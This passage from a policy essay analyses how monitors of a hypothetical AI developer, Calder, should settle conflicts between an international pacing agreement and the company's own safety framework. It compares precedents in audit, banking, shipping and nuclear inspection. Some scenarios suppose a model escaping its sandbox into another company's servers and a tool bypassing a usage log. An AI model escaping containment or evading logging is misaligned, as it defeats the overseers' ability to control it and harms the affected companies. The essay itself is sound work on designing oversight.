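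In late May, Anthropic had offered ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that the American restrictions complicated talks that were already slow. By September 10, ENISA was testing Mythos 5 but did not have the newer Mythos 5.1. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that Anthropic also declined to give Britain's AI Security Institute Mythos 5.1 before release, though similar American organisations got it.

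No law had required Anthropic to give ENISA access, so the company did not have to choose between breaking American law and breaking European law. It might have faced that choice if the order had lasted longer, because the European Commission's power to demand access for an evaluation took effect about a month after the order ended.

The order's legal basis was shaky. Mayer Brown notes that the Commerce Department had long held that using software remotely is not an export, and an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Secrecy also made the order harder to plan around. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the government does not publish letters of this kind, so a monitor might be unable to read the rule that ended its access. Yoo (2026) reports in *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI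 safety institutes, South Korean official says* that representatives of national AI safety institutes, meeting in Seoul in July, asked for relevant information from the United States before any similar action.

### American inspectors and Chinese audit firms

The United States and China went through a much longer conflict of laws over inspections. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges, wherever those firms are based. Congress created it in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and other companies. More than 50 foreign jurisdictions comply with its inspection requirements, according to the National Law Review (2022). China refused for years to allow full inspections. Chinese rules restricted taking audit papers out of the country, and a securities law in force since 2020 bars foreign regulators from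 gathering evidence there directly.

Audit firms in China could not obey both the US and Chinese governments. In 2011 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) demanded audit papers from Deloitte's Shanghai firm about a client suspected of fraud. The firm refused, saying that Chinese law forbade it to hand them over. In 2014 an SEC administrative judge ordered a six-month suspension for the Chinese affiliates of the four largest accounting networks. The affiliates settled the following year for $500,000 each, but the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board still lacked full access to audit records in China.

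Congress tried a different kind of pressure in December 2020 with the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which penalized the audited companies for China's refusal. If Chinese authorities kept the PCAOB from fully inspecting a company's auditor for three years in a row, the SEC had to ban trading in the company's shares. Congress later shortened this to two years. In 2021 the PCAOB formally determined that the authorities' position prevented complete inspections in mainland China and Hong Kong. About 200 companies then faced removal from American exchanges.

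On August 26, 2022, the PCAOB signed a protocol with China's securities regulator and finance ministry that gave the PCAOB sole discretion over which firms and audits to inspect. The PCAOB's *Fact Sheet* adds that inspectors could see complete audit papers, keep information they needed, and interview or take testimony from anyone who had worked on the audits. It also called the protocol "only a first step", because the Chinese authorities still had to honour it.

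They appear to have done so. The PCAOB sent 32 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks, where they inspected eight audits by KPMG's mainland firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Resets the Clock on Delisting for China-Based Companies*. The PCAOB's *Fact Sheet* (2022) says that its investigators chose their own witnesses, the Chinese regulator arranged for the witnesses to appear, and the authorities facilitated every interview that inspectors requested during fieldwork. In December the PCAOB announced that it had obtained complete access for the first time and withdrew its earlier determination.

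Most of this comes from the PCAOB itself, which had an interest in announcing a success. But its inspectors evidently were able to see flawed work, because their reports, published in May 2023, described serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits.

Two weeks before the protocol, five large state-controlled companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced plans to withdraw from the New York Stock Exchange. They cited costs and low trading volumes, among other reasons, but leaving also put their future audits out of the PCAOB's reach. An AI developer with something to hide might likewise give up a foreign market to avoid inspection.

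Only governments could end this conflict, because neither the auditors nor the inspectors could change Chinese law. The threat worked partly because Chinese companies wanted American investors' money and partly because a year of full access did not remove it. Orrick (2022) explains that the PCAOB decides every year whether its access is complete, and that the 2022 decision only restarted the countdown. Even with this pressure, 21 months passed between the Act and the first inspections under the protocol. An AI monitor with 72 hours to report an incident would need governments to have resolved any such conflict beforehand.

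### Whose rules count as international

China let American inspectors apply an American standard in return for access to American capital. It has less reason to accept an American plan for slowing AI. In his September essay on pacing the frontier, Amodei asked for cooperation with China, but also warned that a Chinese lead in AI would pose a "grave danger" and called for continued restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance (ABC News, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, 2026).

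The phrase "Cold War playbook", which Alberto attributes to Xi Jinping, comes from an editorial in the *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper. The editorial describes the essay as "packed with containment provisions targeting China". In a longer extract in Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*, the editorial accuses Amodei of trying to hold China back through "regulatory monopolies" and exclude the country from global AI governance.

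China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, made a related complaint in a Chinese internet policy journal. The Insider's *Китай обвинил ИИ-компании США в разжигании конфронтации* quotes him as writing that some countries use talk of "national security" to limit other states' access to advanced technology. The June order gives this complaint some support, since for two weeks it blocked even America's allies from accessing two models.

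Chinese officials have their own reasons to call a proposal "containment." A slowdown would be less attractive to a country that sees AI as a source of economic growth and national power, and the label lets them avoid saying which limits China would accept. But the objection is serious, because a pacing agreement could preserve an American lead while chip controls widened it. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asks what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States keeps restricting China's access to computing power.

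The two governments may disagree less about the dangers than about who writes the rules. Mint reports that China's internet regulator has updated its AI safety framework, in which it warns about AI-assisted cyberattacks and stresses the need to watch for technology moving beyond human control. China is also gathering support abroad, and formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July, according to Asia Times (2026). DW reports that Xi has said no single country should dominate AI.

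A standard shared by the United States and its allies and one that China agrees with 28 partners are both international in the sense that they cross borders, but neither binds a country that has not joined it. A monitor should therefore treat a rule as part of its international mandate only if the developer's host state has accepted the rule or the developer has itself signed a pledge. It should also name the agreement and its parties in each verdict. The Chinese government can then believe a verdict such as "Calder complied with the twelve-country pacing agreement" without conceding that twelve countries may set rules for China.

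This test would not prevent every clash. If Calder did business in both blocs, one could require it to submit a safety report on terms that the other's secrecy laws forbade.

### Five rules for settling a conflict

A monitor could use any of five rules when its mandates conflict. The table applies each of them to Calder's three cases.

| Rule | Repair that exceeds the training cap | Escape within Calder's own network | Classified software flaw |
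|---|---|---|---|
| The stricter duty prevails | No answer, because one duty calls for more training and the other for less | Calder treats the model as having failed | No answer, because both duties are strict |
| Law outranks company policy | Calder obeys the cap, and the fault remains | No law is at stake, so Calder follows its framework | No answer, because both duties are legal ones |
| The monitor notifies both sides | Useful if the board and the member states reply within 30 days | Both sides see both verdicts | The notice itself may be a crime |
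| An emergency exception applies | Calder may make the repair, if somebody confirms that it is only a repair | Unnecessary | Protects a warning only if the host state's secrecy law allows it |
| A separate panel decides | The panel can permit the repair, if it acts quickly | The panel can say which verdict governs the model's use | The panel cannot overrule the host state's courts |

Following the stricter duty works well when two standards regulate the same thing. If one requires incident reports within 72 hours and the other within 24, Calder should report within 24. This approach fails when the duties protect different things. In the Syrian case, being strict about violence meant removing the posts and being strict about free expression meant restoring them, so Meta could not decide by following the stricter duty.

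A simple rule is to put law above company policy, as the Oversight Board's charter does, because a company can hardly promise its monitor that it will break the law. But suppose Calder's host state, worried about a war, orders the company to give the state's armed forces a new model before the security tests are finished. The company's own policy is then the only safeguard, and this rule overrides it. The monitor should still record that Calder broke its policy under a government order, so that the public doesn't assume the release was safe because it was legal.

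Notifying both sides lets the people who wrote the rules change or waive them, which a monitor has no authority to do. An information barrier between the mandates would need an exception for such notices. Notification fails if the government forbids the monitor to mention the conflict. A letter like the one Anthropic received could bar an inspector from a model without being made public. The monitor could at least mark the commitment as undetermined, and the member states could agree in advance to treat an unexplained gap as a reason for further inspection.

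An emergency exception is necessary because some faults can't wait for a waiver, but a developer could abuse it. Calder might describe an ordinary upgrade as an urgent repair, and retraining that removes a fault can also make a model more capable. Governments can misjudge emergencies too. The June order was meant to keep dangerous hacking abilities away from foreigners, but it also deprived people protecting networks in friendly countries of a defensive tool. So the exception should have a limit that inspectors can measure. The agreement might allow repair runs of up to 5% above the cap, which would cover Calder's 4%. The monitor would watch the run, and the model would stay out of use until the monitor confirmed what had changed.

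A separate panel can weigh both duties and publish its reasons, as the Oversight Board does, but it is slow. Meta removed the Syrian posts within minutes, and Assad's government fell the day after the second one appeared, but the Board did not rule until about ten months later. At that pace, Calder would have missed its 30-day deadline before the panel had properly started. A panel also needs members whom both sides accept, and China has complained about who makes the rules. If Americans and their allies held most of the seats, Beijing would see little difference between a panel's ruling and an American one.

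No single rule handles all three of Calder's cases, so the agreement should use different rules for different conflicts. When standards conflict, staff should be allowed to use the model only if it passes the stricter test, and the monitor should report both results. When rules conflict, Calder should first take whatever step it can reverse, usually withdrawing the model. The monitor would notify the board and the shared office the same day, and a small standing panel would have perhaps ten days to approve a repair. If the hospital could not safely stop using the model, the panel could let it continue with a human checking each answer.

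Member states would have to address a conflict of laws before it arises. Each could exempt three facts from its secrecy and export-control laws: when an incident happened, whose systems it reached, and whether the danger continues. Calder could then report within 72 hours that a model had entered another company's servers and that staff had shut it down, without describing the classified flaw. A cleared inspector could examine the rest under managed access. The states could also decide each year whether access remains complete, as the PCAOB does, and agree that developers in any country that withdraws the exemption would lose market access.

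## Whether one body should hold both mandates

Calder's hypothetical monitor has held both mandates so far. Instead, the member states could appoint one body to check the cap on computation, and Calder's board or a regulator could appoint another to check the safety framework. There is no example yet at an AI developer, so the choice has to rest on argument, economic theory and the experience of other industries.

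### The case for one body

Both mandates need much of the same evidence. At Calder, one log showed both that a model had failed its security tests and that the company had an incident to report. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) see a similar overlap between three levels of audit: the model, the systems around it (such as access controls and monitoring) and governance (such as who may approve a release). Auditing all three costs the most, but they expect some savings from joint planning and shared evidence.

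The two mandates require only some of the same evidence. A monitor checking the international cap needs chip invoices, which don't show whether a security test was honest. Checking the developer's own safety framework involves hearing engineers argue about test results, and the member states don't need to know about those arguments. It makes sense to collect shared evidence once, but two bodies can still read the same log and reach separate verdicts.

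Advocates of one body also worry about security, because every extra inspector might leak or steal a model. Gomez and colleagues accept that access to technical information improves an audit but also increases this risk. If each inspector has a 1% chance of causing a leak in a given year, the risk of a leak that year is about 6% with six inspectors and about 11% with twelve.

These figures depend on the number of people, not on how many bodies employ them. Two bodies of six people are no riskier than one body of twelve unless one of the two is harder to vet, as a foreign team may be. Inspectors are also a small part of the problem, because companies' own staff far outnumber them. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached the level of security that would probably stop criminal syndicates or dishonest insiders, though companies have tightened their security since then.

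The remaining argument for a single body is that too few people have the expertise to staff two. Gomez and colleagues think this shortage mainly affects audits of the model itself. Ordinary IT and security auditors can do much of the work on the surrounding systems, and governance audits use established methods. A second body that counted chips and checked job registers would therefore take few specialists from the first. It would need more specialists if it also had to judge whether Calder had retrained a model to repair it or to improve it.

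All three arguments are better reasons for collecting evidence once than for having only one body judge it.

### Whether two monitors are harder to capture

If one body holds both mandates, a company that wants lenient treatment has to win over only that body. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) models this problem formally. In the model, the company knows things about itself that regulators have to discover, and regulators will hide what they know in return for favours. Splitting the tasks and means of monitoring between several regulators gives each less room for a corrupt deal, which can leave society better off.

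This result depends on what the regulators know about each other. Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet (2010), in *The Public Management of Risk*, explain that the regulators in the earlier model have different information and are kept from sharing it. Neither can be sure what the other has found, which makes it harder for either to strike an efficient secret deal with the company. Two AI monitors that shared all their evidence would lose this protection.

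Hiriart and colleagues' model does not require a barrier between the two monitors. One inspects a company before any accident, the other investigates after one, and both try to find out whether the company took proper care. The model assumes that the cost of hiding a bribe rises faster than the bribe's size. If the cost is the square of the size, for example, hiding one payment of 4 costs 16, but hiding two payments of 2 costs only 8 in total. A company can split its payments this way if it deals with the same monitor before and after an accident, but not if the monitors are separate. A separate later monitor may also expose the earlier deal.

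Canada's transport department once investigated air crashes as well as setting the safety rules and running airports. The government later gave the investigations to an independent board.

An AI evaluator would be more likely to want a renewed contract or a job than a bribe, but similar reasoning suggests that the monitor who approved Calder's sandbox should not lead the inquiry after a model escapes from it. Separating approval from investigation does not require separating the internal and international mandates. A single body could hold both and leave serious accidents to an outside investigator.

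### Whether one body would neglect the harder task

A monitor with two jobs may spend too much time on the one that is easier to measure. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) illustrates the problem with a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests did not measure.

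Their model can be applied to Calder's monitor. Suppose its staff spend t₁ hours adding up computation and t₂ hours judging security tests. Their employer sees only an imperfect measure of each effort. It pays a salary b, plus bonuses at rates a₁ and a₂ on the two measures. If the errors in the measures are independent, with variances v₁ and v₂, the job is worth this much to the staff:

a₁t₁ + a₂t₂ + b − C(t₁ + t₂) − ½r(a₁²v₁ + a₂²v₂)

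The first three terms are expected pay. C is the cost of working, which Holmstrom and Milgrom assume depends only on total effort. The last term is the cost of uncertain pay to people who dislike risk, and r measures how much they dislike it.

Staff can move hours freely between the two tasks, so they will spend all their time on the one with the higher bonus. To get both tasks done, the employer must set the two bonuses at the same rate. But if v₂ is very large, a bonus for judging security tests would depend mostly on luck, and staff would demand extra pay to accept it. The best policy may then be a fixed salary with no bonuses, provided that staff do a reasonable amount of work without them.

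Holmstrom and Milgrom find that if an employer can divide work between two people, one should get the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other should get the rest. This supports specialization, but dividing tasks by how easy they are to measure doesn't match the division between the mandates. Calder's framework might require quarterly reports to the board, which are easy to check, while the agreement requires someone to decide whether a training run was really a repair. The model supports having one team handle the easily measured tasks under both texts and another handle the tasks that require judgment.

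A single body could also protect the harder task by giving it a separate budget and not rewarding staff for the number of inspections they complete. Member states would have to cooperate, since they may be tempted to ask for more inspections because inspections are easy to count.

### When several people give the orders

In economics, an agent does a task on behalf of a principal. Bernheim and Whinston (1986) studied agents with several principals, such as a brand manager who answers to both the marketing and finance departments. Each principal pursues its own aims, though the principals could often do better by acting together.

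If Calder had two monitors, they might make incompatible demands of the company. Appointing a single monitor would shift the conflict to the monitor, which would then have two clients. Calder's board might want the monitor's staff to spend April on security tests, while the member states wanted them to count chips.

Principals can hinder each other even when they want the same thing. *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making* (Gailmard, 2009) models two legislative committees that oversee one agency. Each committee pays for its own investigations, but both learn the results, so each is tempted to leave the investigating to the other.

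Suppose two monitors could each investigate the tool that bypassed Calder's usage log. An investigation costs $3 million and has a 50% chance of finding out what happened, which is worth $10 million to each monitor. One investigation is worth $5 million to each, so one of them has reason to pay for it. A second, independent investigation would raise the chance of success to 75%. That is worth another $2.5 million to each monitor, so neither would pay $3 million for it, even though it is worth $5 million to the two together.

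Two monitors who share everything may therefore investigate less than they should. Gailmard notes that more effective investigations can worsen the problem, because each monitor can more easily rely on the other's work instead of doing its own. The model assumes that each monitor decides separately. The two could avoid much of the problem by agreeing in writing who investigates what and splitting the cost.

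### How distrust spreads

People who stop trusting a monitor in one role may stop trusting it in the other. United Nations weapons inspectors in Iraq had a similar problem in January 1999, when American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used their work to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. The reports gave Iraq and its supporters a reason to dismiss the inspectors' findings about weapons, even though those findings could still have been accurate. The Security Council replaced the inspectorate that December.

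Suppose the public learned that Calder's monitor had softened a report on the company's security tests to keep its contract. A rival government would wonder whether the monitor had also softened its report on the training cap. If two bodies held the mandates, the scandal might discredit only one of them. But if both relied on the same records from the same discredited staff, having two bodies would not reassure anyone.

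### State and federal bank examiners

The most detailed evidence on two supervisors of one company comes from American banking. In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014) studied banks that state and federal examiners inspect in turn, swapping every 12 or 18 months depending mainly on the bank's size. Because the examiners alternate on a schedule, a bank cannot choose the more lenient one for its next inspection, and federal inspections are not triggered by trouble at the bank.

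Both sets of examiners use the same rules to rate banks from 1 (the best) to 5. Banks take part in the rotation only if their last rating was 1 or 2. Agarwal and colleagues compared the ratings each bank received from the two sets of examiners between 1996 and 2010.

Federal examiners were consistently tougher. They made 62% of all downgrades, and 69% of those that took a bank to a rating of 3 or worse. State examiners made 55% of the upgrades, partly reversing the federal downgrades. The gap was widest in ratings of bank management, where examiners probably have the most discretion.

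Banks also reported more bad loans, more capital and lower profits when it was the federal examiners' turn, though their lending grew at the same rate whichever examiner had the turn. Some of these figures began to change in the six months before federal examiners arrived, which suggests that banks were preparing for the visit.

States with a wider gap between the two sets of ratings had more bank failures. A gap one standard deviation wider predicted a 40% higher likelihood that an individual bank would later fall into severe distress. Agarwal and colleagues do not treat this as proof that lenient examiners caused these outcomes, because the gap did not vary randomly between states.

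They found no evidence that corruption or hopes of a bank job explained the leniency. State examiners were softer relative to federal ones when local unemployment was high and in states that spent less of their budget on training. The examiners seem to have worried that a crackdown would hurt the local economy, and some may have lacked the skills to spot problems.

The state supervisors' association, CSBS (2012), objected strongly to an earlier draft. It argued that state and federal examiners coordinate no matter who leads, and that the harsher rating is not necessarily the right one. State examiners know local conditions, and the association called the tension between the two sides "natural and productive". These are fair points about what a rating means, but coordination should bring the ratings closer together, which makes the remaining gap harder to dismiss.

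Two AI monitors could likewise read the same clause differently, and Calder would learn to prepare for the stricter one. It could do this more easily if the monitors took turns. State and federal examiners had overseen these banks at the same time until the rotation began. The banks' ratings then became more lenient relative to those of similar banks outside the rotation. Two AI monitors should therefore examine the same period instead of alternating.

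A monitor that cares about the host state's economy might be lenient with Calder just when the company is struggling, even if no one has captured it. Rules against bribes and job offers would not prevent this kind of leniency.

The study doesn't show whether one body would do better than two. It concerns examiners who apply a single standard, so it is stronger evidence against giving two monitors the same question than against giving them different questions.

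### Ships with two sets of certificates

In shipping, the same organizations have checked compliance with both private and international rules for decades. These classification societies, such as Lloyd's Register and Bureau Veritas, are private organizations that set technical rules and check whether ships meet them. De Bruyne's *Tort Law and the Regulation of Classification Societies* describes their two roles. A shipowner pays a society to certify that a ship meets the society's own rules, and insurers and cargo owners rely on the certificate. The society may also check whether the ship meets treaty safety rules on behalf of the flag state, the country where the ship is registered.

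According to Deutsche Flagge's *Classification societies*, some states delegate nearly all of this work, while Germany delegates only narrowly defined tasks. Germany authorizes eight societies, including the China Classification Society, which it authorizes in two of four areas. So even countries that distrust each other can accept each other's technical inspectors for some work.

The roles can clash when a ship fails. ILT's *Classification societies* explains that a society must then withdraw the ship's long-term certificate on behalf of the Dutch inspectorate, although it may issue a short-term one. In doing so, the society acts against a customer that could take its business elsewhere. Erasmus University Rotterdam points out that this public work may also require decisions against the interests of fellow societies.

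The tanker Erika broke up off Brittany in December 1999 and polluted the French coast. The Italian classification society RINA had certified the ship both under its own rules and on behalf of Malta, the flag state. A French court found that RINA had renewed the ship's private certificate under commercial pressure, and fined it €375,000. RINA argued that it shared Malta's immunity from foreign courts, but the appeal judges held that it had given up any such immunity by taking part in the case.

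In November 2002 the Bahamas-flagged tanker Prestige began to leak off Spain. The American Bureau of Shipping, a classification society, had certified the ship both under its own rules and, on behalf of the Bahamas, under international conventions. Spain and Portugal refused to shelter the ship, and it was towed out into the Atlantic, where it broke apart in rough seas and spilled about 64,000 tons of oil. Spain sued the society in the United States and lost in 2012, because the appeals court found no adequate evidence that the society had been reckless.

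Neither disaster proves the double role was to blame. The Erika case points to commercial pressure, which would exist even if a society did only private work, and the decision to send the Prestige back to sea made matters worse. But both cases show how one mistake can undermine two certificates. If a surveyor misses a certain kind of crack one time in ten, two surveyors working independently would both miss it one time in a hundred, while a single surveyor whose visit serves for both certificates would still miss it one time in ten.

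The European Union responded by supervising the societies more closely rather than splitting their roles. Its rules now require the societies it recognizes to set up an independent body that assesses the quality of their work.

The double role also complicates legal responsibility. In *LG and Others v Rina SpA and Ente Registro Italiano Navale* (2020), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a Panamanian-flagged ferry that sank in 2006, killing more than 1,000 people. The court held that the classification societies that had certified the ferry could claim immunity only for work that used Panama's public powers. De Bruyne argues that the double role can weaken the threat of lawsuits, which otherwise encourages classification societies to be careful.

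International inspectors often have legal immunity. If an AI monitor held both mandates, that immunity could also protect it from liability for careless checks of the developer's own safety commitments. Its founding documents should make clear that the immunity does not cover such carelessness.

### Nuclear inspectors who share instruments

Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, already combines something like the two mandates. Under the 1957 treaty that created it, European Commission inspectors check nuclear companies directly. They must make sure that nobody diverts nuclear material from the uses the companies themselves have declared, and that the Community keeps its safeguards promises to other countries and international organizations. However, a company's declaration about uranium is much narrower than an AI safety framework.

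The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects many of the same plants as Euratom. During negotiations on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s, the Soviet Union objected that relying on Euratom alone would let Western Europe inspect itself. The agreement, in force since 1977, lets the IAEA use Euratom's work but requires that the IAEA be able to reach its own conclusions.

For years the two inspectorates duplicated much of each other's work. In 1992 they agreed to share more equipment and analysis, and to send only one inspector where one was enough. The IAEA still decides for itself whether states have kept their promises. It can also check a shared reading against other evidence, which Krawec notes includes news reports and scientific papers.

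This is the most encouraging precedent for two AI monitors, because it shows that two inspectorates can share evidence and still reach their own conclusions. Their work is easier than the monitors' would be at Calder, however, because uranium can be weighed and national regulators, not the inspectorates, decide whether a reactor is safe to run.

### Volkswagen's monitor and auditor

Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017 to crimes connected with cheating on diesel emissions tests. Its plea agreement required an independent compliance monitor, and a separate civil settlement required an independent compliance auditor. Larry Thompson, a former US deputy attorney general, held both positions. HSBC's monitor similarly held several positions.

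As monitor, Thompson assessed whether Volkswagen's compliance programme could prevent and detect fraud and environmental violations, and he reported confidentially to prosecutors. As auditor, he checked whether Volkswagen kept the promises in its civil settlement, such as separating the staff who tested cars for certification from those who developed them. He made these yearly audit reports public. Both appointments ended in 2020.

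So one team could use what it learned about the company for both jobs, while separate documents set different tasks and publication rules for each. But the two clients were parts of the same government and wanted much the same thing, so Thompson never had to convince a foreign rival that Volkswagen had kept a promise made to that rival.

| | Classification societies | Euratom and the IAEA | Volkswagen |
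|---|---|---|---|
| Who inspects | One private society in both roles | Two public inspectorates | One person with two appointments |
| What they check | The society's own rules and treaty safety rules | Companies' declared uses of nuclear material and states' promises | A compliance programme and the terms of a civil settlement |
| Who pays | The shipowner | Governments | Volkswagen |
| Main weakness as a model for AI | One mistake can spoil both certificates | Nuclear material is easier to measure | Both clients belonged to one government |

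### Three designs for AI

The simplest design is one body with one team. It suits the present because a monitor has almost no international obligations to check. An evaluator already working inside a developer could check a few clear international pledges with little extra work. This design would become inadequate once a rival government had to rely on the evaluator's findings, because that government would have no say over the people who made them.

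Another option is one body with two divisions that share vetting, offices and an evidence store but have separate heads, budgets and reports. An information barrier could keep some findings from crossing between them. This arrangement would protect the harder task from neglect and might work well among allies. Its main weakness is that the director could put pressure on both divisions. A scandal in one would also damage the other, since outsiders would see the same name on both reports.

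Two bodies could instead share raw evidence and judge it separately. Belfield's proposal goes partway towards this. National regulators would oversee developers, and an international agency would monitor the national systems. Countries without a certified system could not import advanced chips, which would give governments a reason to cooperate. The agency would still need some direct access to developers' records to avoid depending on what national regulators chose to pass on.

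Two bodies that share evidence seem the best choice for an agreement between rivals. They can avoid most of the duplicated work, and the rival does not have to trust a monitor that Calder or its host state selected. The extra cost would be harder to justify among close allies, who could start with two divisions of a single body.

If the two bodies share evidence, each should see only what is relevant to its mandate, and neither should see the other's draft conclusions until both have filed their verdicts. These limits would not restore the separation in Laffont and Martimort's model, but they would make it harder for the bodies to agree on a convenient answer.

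Two separate bodies would also need to check the evidence they share, because a false log would mislead both. Each could collect a random tenth of the computing records directly from Calder's machines, without telling Calder or the other body which tenth it had chosen. A written division of the remaining work, with a minimum budget for each body, would stop either from leaving the expensive investigations to the other.
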